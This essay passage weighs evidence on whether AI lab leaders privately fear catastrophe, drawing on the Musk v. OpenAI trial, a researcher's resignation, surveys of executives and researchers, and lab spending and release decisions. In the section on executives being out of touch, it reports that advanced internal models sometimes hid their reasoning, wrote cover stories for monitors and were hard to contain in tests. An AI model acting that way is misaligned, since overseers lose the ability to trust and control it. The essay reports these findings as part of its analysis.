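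In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", meaning a world in which whoever controls the first human-level AI controls everyone else. They shared Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one, but told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions, and that they had kept quiet until then because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman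 as partners. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough.

A dictatorship that could never be overthrown would count as an existential catastrophe, since it would permanently deprive humanity of its future. But it calls for a different response from the danger that nobody can control the AI at all. Someone who fears that the wrong person will control AGI can reasonably try to build it first, and OpenAI's founding fits this fear much better than the fear that nobody will control it. If the danger is that nobody will control AGI, building it first helps only if the builder is more careful than the others, and joining the race may leave everyone less time to be careful.

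On the second, the founders seem to have been fairly optimistic. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. If he believed that, he had little reason to see his own lab as the dangerous one. He was also trying to persuade a donor who was losing patience, which is when people tend to promise things within three years. (Eight years later, by Pachocki's account, no lab had solved it well enough to keep racing for much longer.)

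Musk's lawyers attached some of these messages to court filings, and OpenAI published others on its website in March and December 2024, including several in which Musk demands money or control. Each side released messages it thought would help it win the argument. The lawsuit was about who owned what and who had promised what, so most of the messages are too. The founders mention control often and extinction rarely in them, but this doesn't show that they hardly thought about extinction, because the lawyers weren't looking for messages about it.

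### Under oath in Oakland

Before the trial began, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers restricted testimony about human extinction. Musk wanted to call Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed Russell to testify that AI is transformative, that it carries substantial risks without more work on controlling it, and that companies have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks. It barred his fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed at a hearing that Russell did not adopt them as his own. The judge held that an expert can't simply relay hearsay, and that the risk of unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighed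 the estimates' value as evidence.

Her objection applies well beyond that courtroom. People repeat many of the probabilities in circulation without knowing how the original source arrived at them.

She also excluded a series of posts from May 17, 2024, in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. She didn't name him, but the date and description fit Jan Leike. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recalls that Leike wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". She ruled that the posts were hearsay and irrelevant to the legal point for which Musk offered them. The ruling limits what a jury may hear in one lawsuit, but it doesn't weaken the posts as evidence of what a senior insider thought of OpenAI's priorities.

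In late April, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI for becoming a for-profit. OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk, and he said it did. The lawyer then asked whether xAI, his own company, suffers from that risk. "Yes," Musk said, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. This second answer is more believable than the first because it hurt his case. Musk accepted under oath that his company poses the type of risk he accuses a competitor of creating. We don't learn how large he thinks that risk is, because "safety risk" could cover anything from bad medical advice to the end of the world.

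The next day his own lawyer asked him for the worst case, and he replied "that AI kills everyone". The judge told him not to make any more such statements. She had a sharper exchange with Musk's lawyer Steven Molo, with whom she also often clashed, when he argued that extinction was a real risk and that "we all could die". Two outlets reported her answer differently. TechRadar reported that she called it ironic that Musk, despite these risks, "is creating a company that is in the exact space". NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* has "eviscerating" instead of "creating". The first version means that Musk is building the thing he fears, and the second that he is wrecking a company that works on it. The first makes more sense given her next remark, that some people wouldn't want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands. Since reports of a remark made in open court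 can differ this much, a remark that somebody recalls from a private dinner deserves much less trust.

The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off* quotes the judge as saying, "We're not going to talk about extinction in this case." This is the main limit of the trial as evidence of leaders' private views. Lawyers could hardly ask Altman or Brockman under oath how likely they thought human extinction was, so their silence on the subject doesn't show that they are calm about it.

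Brockman's journal ought to be the best evidence in the case, since people don't usually write a journal for an audience. Musk's lawyers read out entries from 2017 in which Brockman called one plan the only chance "to get out from Elon", foresaw "a very nasty fight" over turning OpenAI into a for-profit, and noted that he might make $1 billion. Musk's lawyer put Brockman's present stake at $30 billion. Brockman testified that he had wanted fair compensation. The excerpts don't show whether he also feared AI, because the lawyers were trying to prove that he had enriched himself and would have had no reason to read out any entries about its dangers.

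Brockman and Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, also described a staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk explained why he was leaving. Brockman recalled Musk saying that he would build AGI at Tesla and wouldn't work on safety there, because catching up with Google mattered most. By Brockman's account, Musk said, "If the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not, there's no purpose." Achiam remembered Musk wanting to build AGI very fast because he was so worried that somebody else would misuse it. Achiam told him in front of everyone that this was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass.

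Both witnesses work for the company Musk was suing and own large stakes in it (Achiam's is worth over $50 million), and they were recalling a meeting from eight years earlier. But their accounts agree, and Musk's emails from that winter repeatedly express the same urgency about Google. If they are right, Musk's fear of AI was his reason for going faster.

Achiam's colleagues later gave him a golden trophy in the shape of a jackass, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". It came from Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. A joke trophy is weak evidence, but it is one of the few signs of Amodei's views that can't be attributed to marketing, because in 2018 he had no company of his own to promote and no investors to impress.

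Altman also talked about control when he testified on May 12. He said the founders had not thought that any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He described a "particularly hair-raising" moment when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk suggested it might pass to his children. His account matches the 2017 emails, which makes it more credible, though it was also the story most useful to his defense. He added that if OpenAI found a safety reason not to sell some piece of research, Microsoft would not get to sell it either. This describes what the contract allows, but not whether OpenAI has ever used that right.

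Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, came up mainly as witnesses to Altman's character. While questioning Altman, Musk's lawyer said Sutskever had told the board in November 2023 about a consistent pattern of lying. The lawyer said Murati and two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had also accused Altman of dishonesty, including about safety processes. Altman disputed the lawyer's description and said there had been a breakdown of trust. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

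If Altman did mislead his own board about safety, his public statements, both reassuring and frightening, are a poorer guide to his beliefs. None of this concerns how dangerous AI is, and some of it reached the jury as a lawyer's summary inside a question, after the judge had told jurors that lawyers' questions are not facts. By contrast, Jeremy Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board, testified that he had not seen the company put profit ahead of safety.

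Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said the company's early interest in OpenAI came from competition, since Google seemed to be leaving Microsoft behind. In his testimony, Brockman described Satya Nadella as someone Musk could reach when OpenAI needed computing power. These accounts explain Microsoft's interest and how OpenAI got its computing power, but not how Nadella saw the risks of AI.

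On May 18 the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on timing, the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, let alone whether the founders had meant what they said about safety.

### Coxon and his colleagues

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*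 and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) both reproduce the post.

Coxon alleged that lab leaders describe the danger more mildly in public than they do inside the labs. Critics of the labs usually suspect the opposite, that leaders exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentions that suspicion in its report on the resignation.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares is fairly convincing evidence that Coxon himself is frightened, but it can't show that he has reported other people's fears accurately. He named no executive and quoted no conversation, and a journalist at Fortune (2026) complained about the lack of "receipts". He says he had been at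 Anthropic for four months, while his critics say six weeks. He spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI, and his post doesn't make clear which company's executives he had heard. People who quit over safety are also likely to be among the most alarmed, and may remember an executive's most fearful remarks better than his ordinary ones.

Some objections to him are weaker. He had obviously planned the publicity, since the Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before his first post, but that doesn't mean he was lying. Some of what he told Mills didn't suit his story. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, which someone who only wanted to hurt the company would have kept to himself. He also said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" there about OpenAI and China.

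Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the labs, rejects the forecast of extinction by 2030 as fantasy in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). But he accepts that Coxon is presumably in a position to report thinking that may be common, if not universal, at the two labs. This distinction seems about right, since Coxon can accurately report what people at the labs fear without being a good judge of whether the fear is justified.

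Two of his former colleagues answered within hours. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them. He wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

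Hubinger's number is about the best evidence we have of private belief inside a lab. He was speaking for himself, under his own name, and what he said about the missing plan was awkward for an employer preparing to sell shares. But the number is only a loose measure of belief, since Axios points out that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Hubinger, a senior researcher, also wrote that "we" believe this, without saying whether "we" included the executives Coxon had in mind.

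Marks's claim is the most interesting of the three and the hardest to check, because he didn't say how many people he had in mind or how he knew what they thought. Worry may well rise with rank, but the explanation could be mundane. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that cared more about safety, so the people who joined early, and who are now senior, were probably more worried than average already. Later recruits may have come for the research or the pay. In that case, senior people would be more worried even if promotion made nobody more worried. Another possible explanation is that senior people see the strongest models first. Marks's claim also took less courage than it might appear, since saying that your bosses are deeply concerned about a danger is rather flattering to them.

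The lack of public disagreement from senior employees, which paddo emphasizes, is weak evidence that they agreed with Coxon. A senior person who thought Coxon was wrong had good reasons to stay out of an argument that tens of millions of people were reading. Axios also cautioned its readers that such vague warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise".

Amodei was the only chief executive who responded directly. He told CNN on September 13, the day after his essay on pacing the frontier, that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Coxon's accusation doesn't fit Amodei well, because he had been giving public risk estimates of 10% to 25% since 2023, which leaves little room for him to be more afraid in private. If executives do understate their fears, the larger gaps are probably among those who have never given a number.

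### The unnamed chief executive

Other evidence is much weaker. In an interview released on November 27, 2025, Tristan Harris, a founder of the Center for Humane Technology and a well-known critic of the industry, argued that AI leaders tell a different story in private than in public (The Diary Of A CEO, 2025). He may be right, but such claims are usually secondhand. For example, a podcast guest might say that a friend had dinner with the head of a big lab, and that the man privately expects disaster but is building AI anyway.

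Suppose you start out thinking it is a coin toss whether the head of some big lab holds that view. If one does, say there is a 90% chance that a story like this ends up on a podcast. If none does, there might still be a 60% chance, because chief executives have dinner with a lot of people, gloomy jokes lose their tone in the retelling, and a dull version would never have made it onto the show. Hearing the story should then move you from 50% to

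0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 60%

These numbers are invented, and a more trusting person could pick others, but the story is evidence only to the extent that it would have been unlikely to turn up if it were false. Because the man is unnamed, nobody can ask him what he said, or whether by "disaster" he meant extinction or mass unemployment. If a second podcast featured the same dinner, told by another friend of a friend, your estimate would still be 60%, but you'd feel as if you had heard it from two people.

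Coxon's post shares part of this weakness, because he doesn't name the executives either. But he claims to have heard them himself, and he can be questioned about it.

### Are executives out of touch?

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, November 24, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who told her that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for whoever was monitoring them. Some insiders thought this was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

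Mills also reported that "multiple" employees of frontier labs feel executives have become out of touch with how severe the risks are. She cited two dozen sources for the claim about unsafe models, but not for this one, and "multiple" could mean three people. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic addressed the complaint in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose pretraining it had delayed to improve security.

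Marks says that concern rises with seniority, while these employees say that the people at the very top don't grasp the problem. Both can be right, because they may be talking about different people. Marks compared employees with one another, and worry could rise through the research ranks and then drop among executives who spend their days with investors and officials. He also works at Anthropic, and Mills didn't say where the complaining employees worked. If they were all at OpenAI, the two accounts describe different companies and don't conflict.

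They may also mean different things by concern. A chief executive can put a 25% chance on catastrophe and not know what a model did in a recent test. To the researchers who ran the test, he will seem out of touch, although his estimate may be higher than theirs. The reports were also two months apart. Internal models improved a lot that autumn, and the people who work with them every day would have revised their opinions first, so both Marks in September and the employees in November could have been right.

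Another possibility is that the employees were judging conduct. They can't see what an executive believes any better than we can, but they can see him approve a training run. An executive who is convinced that others will build AI anyway might be as frightened as his staff and still approve it. Mills's sources gave some support to this reading when they said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. That is nearly the opposite of accusing executives of being out of touch, because they can't choose profits over safety unless they know there is a danger.

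The employees who talk to reporters are probably more alarmed than those who don't, and almost any executive would look complacent beside them. Marks had nothing to gain by calling his bosses careless. So neither source is neutral, and neither includes an executive's account of his own beliefs. On balance, there is good evidence that senior researchers at Anthropic are seriously worried, because some of them have said so under their own names. The evidence is thin for executives other than Amodei. Better evidence would require asking people at every rank of a lab the same question, about the same outcome over the same time span, and letting them answer anonymously.

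## What do surveys show about executives, researchers and staff?

Nobody seems to have published an anonymous survey of beliefs about AI risk inside a frontier lab, at any rank. Pollsters have questioned chief executives whose companies mostly buy AI, and researchers who mostly work at universities. We can't infer from their answers what Altman or Hassabis thinks, but the answers show how common serious worry is among people who know the business or the technology, and how much a figure can depend on the question asked.

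### Chief executives

In June 2023 Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, polled chief executives at an online summit he had convened, and 119 answered. Egan reported for CNN, in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, that 8% said AI could destroy humanity in five years and 34% said it could do so in ten. The other 58% said this could never happen and that they were "not worried". The 42% in the headline combines the first two groups, which total 50 people.

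The 50 came from an invitation-only summit, according to Fortune (2023), so they were not a random sample. The respondents whom Egan names run companies such as Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* describes a gathering of more than 250 people from business, government, academia and entertainment, held partly to give Spielberg an award. A random sample of 119 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, but nobody can calculate the margin for respondents drawn from a guest list.

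The reported answer options also skipped from ten years to never, so an executive who thought AI might destroy humanity in thirty years had no accurate answer to give. And because "could" means only that something is possible, someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could truthfully have been among the 42%.

Sonnenfeld also asked whether the potential catastrophe was overstated. Egan reports that 42% said it was and 58% said it was not. Chief Executive reports the reverse, with 42% believing in catastrophic implications and 58% not, so it's unclear what this question found. If Egan's figures are right, at least 16% of the respondents said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the talk of catastrophe was not overstated (58 + 58 − 100). They may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind, or they may have answered hastily.

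The executives agreed much more about the benefits. Only 13% thought the opportunity was overstated, so at least 29% believed AI could destroy humanity within ten years and also did not think its promise was exaggerated. Several said their companies were using AI for advertising, supply chains and drug discovery. This is only superficially similar to the gap between belief and conduct at the AI companies, because a supermarket that forecasts demand with AI hardly changes the risk of extinction.

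When Sonnenfeld gave the results to CNN, he called them "pretty dark and alarming". About a week later, he warned against "alarmist fatalism" in a commentary on how companies use AI (Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023), in *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point*).

No later poll seems to have asked executives about an AI catastrophe, so the best-known figure for what they believe about AI and extinction is more than three years old and comes from guests at a single afternoon event. Executives still answer many surveys about other worries. Chain Store Age's *Conference Board* reports that 43% of US chief executives ranked uncertainty as their biggest economic concern for 2026.

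### AI researchers

The evidence on researchers is much better. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran its largest survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results. A team at University College London surveyed even more people in summer 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Field surveyed only 111 people, but he asked about the reasoning behind their views.

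| Survey | Emailed | Answered | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 2,778 | Chance that AI better than humans at every task turns out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 38% gave at least 10% |
| Grace and colleagues | The same | The same | Chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the version |
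| Field | 1,090 people in AI research and industry | 111 | "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% agreed |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 authors of recent AI papers | 4,260, of whom 3,718 answered this question | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |

The 38% is the share of researchers who gave a probability of 10% or more, not a probability itself. That share ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

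*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 38% is also conditional. Respondents had to assume that someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task, so anyone who doubts that this will happen would give a lower figure without the condition.

Grace and colleagues found that 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of those optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a similar result from a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits. Sorting the field into doomers and optimists therefore misclassifies many of these researchers.

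#### How far wording moves the answers

Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The first group's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 and the second's in 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the 69-year difference probably comes largely from the wording, though the surrounding questions and instructions also differed.

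The question format also affected the forecasts. Respondents who named the year by which the chance of such AI would reach 50% put it 17 years away on average, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed dates implied 34 years.

The risk estimates were steadier. Each respondent answered the question about extremely bad outcomes and one of three randomly assigned versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment. Three of the four medians were 5% and the other was 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. This is good evidence that the typical answer is not close to zero, but weaker evidence for 5% in particular. AI Impacts lists the concern that people who rarely work with probabilities may write "5%" when they mean something like 0.01%. Asking in four ways wouldn't reveal that habit, because it would shift all four answers in the same direction.

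O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction at all. They argue that the question treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also note that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticized the framing of the extinction question.

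Grace and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that their respondents are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting. But a bad forecast can still accurately reflect what someone believes. The objection is stronger if respondents had no belief before they were asked for a number. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so some of the others may well have made up an answer on the spot.

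#### Who answered

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its 2023 survey. Researchers who were worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered the first question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

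Respondents who had given the subject "a little" or "very little" thought gave a median risk of 5%, the same as everyone else. This is the most convincing check, because activists with a settled view can't have produced that result. AI Impacts also found medians of at least 5% among both academic and industry researchers. The industry group is about as close as this survey comes to the people who build AI commercially.

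The survey still got no reply from 85% of the people it contacted. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, the true share putting it at 10% or more would be 0.38 × 0.15, or about 6%. That assumption is too extreme to believe, but the calculation shows how much the 38% figure depends on non-respondents having roughly the same views as respondents.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their London survey, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analyzed answers from 4,260 people, 4.3% of those they emailed. They offered no payment and acknowledge that the people who chose to reply are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

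Both surveys are also old for this field. The London team published its results in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024. Researchers have since seen much stronger models, and some have surely changed their minds.

### Why 38% and 3% do not conflict

Campaigners who say researchers are frightened can quote the 38%, and skeptics who disagree can quote the 3%. If the same 100 researchers had answered both questions with these results, about 35 of them would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance but named something else as their greatest worry.

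People can consistently give an outcome a substantial probability without naming it as their main worry. A woman of forty might say, if asked, that she has a one in five chance of dying before she is seventy. Asked what worries her most, she may say her mortgage. Her answers are compatible because she was first asked for the probability of a specific outcome, and then asked to name whatever was on her mind.

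The second question also allowed only one answer, and researchers' replies varied widely. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted them by hand into 51 categories. The most common was malicious use, at only 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. The 3.4% looks less negligible beside these figures. It doesn't show that the other researchers were unconcerned about that risk, just as the figure for jobs doesn't show that 93% were unconcerned about jobs.

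The team also lowered the figure for existential risk a little by counting worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, even though some of the people who gave those answers may have had a permanent catastrophe in mind. Because one reply could fall into several categories, the three together total at most 8.4%, still a small minority.

Respondents who agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable (51%) were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Five percent of them did so, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

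O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology". Their finding that 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks gives this some support. The 3.4% figure supports it much less, because a question about people's greatest worry doesn't measure how many others share that worry but rank it lower.

A 10% chance that eight billion people die means 800 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation. A researcher who gives that estimate and then names fake news as her concern is being consistent, but her worry is out of proportion to her estimate. Perhaps the danger seems distant, or she sees nothing she could do about it, or the 10% was only a guess to fill a box. All three explanations could also apply to executives, so a chief executive could sincerely say 25% in public and then spend the week thinking about revenue.

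### Staff, and what people do about their estimates

Surveys show little about whether people inside companies are more or less worried than academics. Field asked respondents to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Industry respondents averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. But the sample included only 14 people in industry and 7 in safety research, and a couple of different replies would have reversed the order of industry and academia. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the people who build AI commercially are the least afraid of it, and that their work matches their beliefs.

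The London survey, which had many more respondents, found a similar pattern. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But "companies" includes any business that employs an AI researcher, and few of those train frontier models.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They saw "a real risk" that AI would advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signers include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who are leaders as well as staff.

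At least 1,171 people at these companies were willing to sign the statement. The share of the workforce that agrees with it is unknown, because some employees may never have seen it and others may have agreed but not signed. The statement also gives no probability and doesn't mention extinction, so someone could sign it out of concern about cyberattacks and still think human extinction very unlikely.

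*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The same caution applies here, because people with many different estimates of the risk can favor that policy.

None of these surveys links a respondent's estimate of the danger to what that person does. Field came closest, by asking "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" The options ran from never to as fast as possible. People who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (an average of 3.4 out of 5), while those who would never build it mostly disagreed (1.8). So preferences did match beliefs, at least about whether we can turn AI off. But a respondent could choose "never" and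 still work on making models more capable.

A survey that measured the gap would have to ask people for their estimate of the risk, what they work on, which projects they have refused and what they would give up to slow AI development. No published survey seems to have done this with researchers or lab staff, and none exists for the top executives of AI companies. Anonymity would be a problem even if those executives agreed to answer. So few people run frontier labs that if one of five respondents put the risk at 60%, reporters would soon work out who it was. A survey that also included founders, chief scientists and board members might reach enough people to keep individual answers anonymous.

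## Do companies spend, release and lobby as if the danger were real?

Companies leave a much better record of what they do than of what their leaders believe. They sign contracts, publish rules and send lobbyists to state capitals, and outsiders can put dates and prices on much of it. The record is harder to interpret, because an action is evidence of belief only if an unworried company would probably have acted differently. For example, a lab that feared its own product might still spend heavily on it in the hope of making it safe, and one with no such fear might hold a product back because its lawyers were nervous.

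### Money

Anthropic is the easiest frontier lab to examine because it had to disclose its finances before it could sell shares. In its prospectus of October 26, 2026, it reported commitments to buy or lease computing power that Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. The total rose to $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and to $900.9 billion eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

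About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. Four quarters at that level would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the first year's bill, even before paying employees. Anthropic has told investors that it must keep growing to afford what it has ordered. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, adds that it owes much of the money however little its customers use its models.

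These contracts are hard to reconcile with a wish to slow down, because a company that expected to slow would want contracts it could cancel. Amodei published his call to pace frontier AI development six weeks before the prospectus. In the week between the prospectus and its first amendment, the stated commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

Still, Anthropic could use the computers to serve customers with existing models or to do safety research, rather than to train stronger models as fast as possible. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can pay its bills if demand disappoints. By Mowshowitz's count, it also had $131 billion on hand in October, enough to cover the first year's commitments with no revenue. So it could afford to slow down for a while. But the low-growth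 plan prepares for customers buying less, and nothing in the schedule suggests that Anthropic has planned for choosing to sell less.

How AI companies use their computers matters more than how many they have. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. Some of the $9.7 billion surely paid for safety research, but Kahn's figures don't separate it, and no frontier lab seems to publish that share regularly. Even an honest lab would struggle to calculate it, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

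In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 4, 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described a future stage called "closing the loop", in which AI agents could build and train models themselves. They warned that this might increase the risk of humans losing control. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude already wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Fortune also described the post as urging an industrywide pause, but in the wording Scientific American quotes, Anthropic wanted only the option of a slowdown or short halt if the world needed one.

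On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, closing the loop is also the core of Anthropic's business plan. This mismatch between warning and spending is hard to explain away, because Anthropic is paying for the same activity that it says could lead to humans losing control. A company that did not believe the warning would spend the money in much the same way, so the spending doesn't show whether Anthropic's leaders believe it, only that any such belief hasn't stopped them from spending.

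#### OpenAI's 20%

The best-known attempt to fix a safety budget in advance failed. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which excluded anything it acquired later. If its supply grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the total. Most people who repeated the figure left out this limit, and OpenAI had little reason to correct them.

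OpenAI seems not to have kept even the smaller promise. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote that month that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", in the resignation posts that Judge Gonzalez Rogers later kept from the jury. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it and moved its work to other groups. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the staff working on the safety of superhuman AI had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16.

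OpenAI could have answered that it had four years to deliver, and that safety work elsewhere in the company also counted. But it had chosen the figure and the team itself, at a time when its chief executive was telling lawmakers how seriously he took the danger. This is probably the most damaging evidence about money, because the comparison is with OpenAI's own promise rather than with what an outsider thinks it should spend.

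### Holding models back

The evidence for restraint is better for releases. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly because it feared setting off a race, the company says. OpenAI set off the race anyway when it released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic may have given up the lead in consumer chatbots, which turned out to be very valuable. Hardly anyone in 2022 foresaw how popular a chatbot would be, so Anthropic had less reason to expect a large loss than it seems in hindsight. Still, a startup with a finished product and no revenue would most likely have launched it if it weren't worried about the risks.

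In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos, and declined to release it to the public. According to *AI, at a Crossroads*, Mythos had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, though some observers thought the announcement was overhyped. A few weeks later Anthropic published a post about AI building itself, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asked whether it was more marketing.

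Releasing Mythos would have brought Anthropic both publicity and revenue, so publicity alone doesn't seem to explain why the company withheld it. But the decision is weak evidence that Anthropic fears extinction. A company whose model can break into every browser has ordinary reasons for caution, such as lawsuits, whether or not it believes that AI will take over the world. Keeping a model from the public also doesn't stop its maker from using it. An Anthropic spokesperson said in November that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

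In May 2024, by contrast, OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, employees told the Washington Post. They said it sent out invitations to the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful. Nobody expected GPT-4o to cause a catastrophe, but the episode shows what OpenAI did when safety testing conflicted with a launch date.

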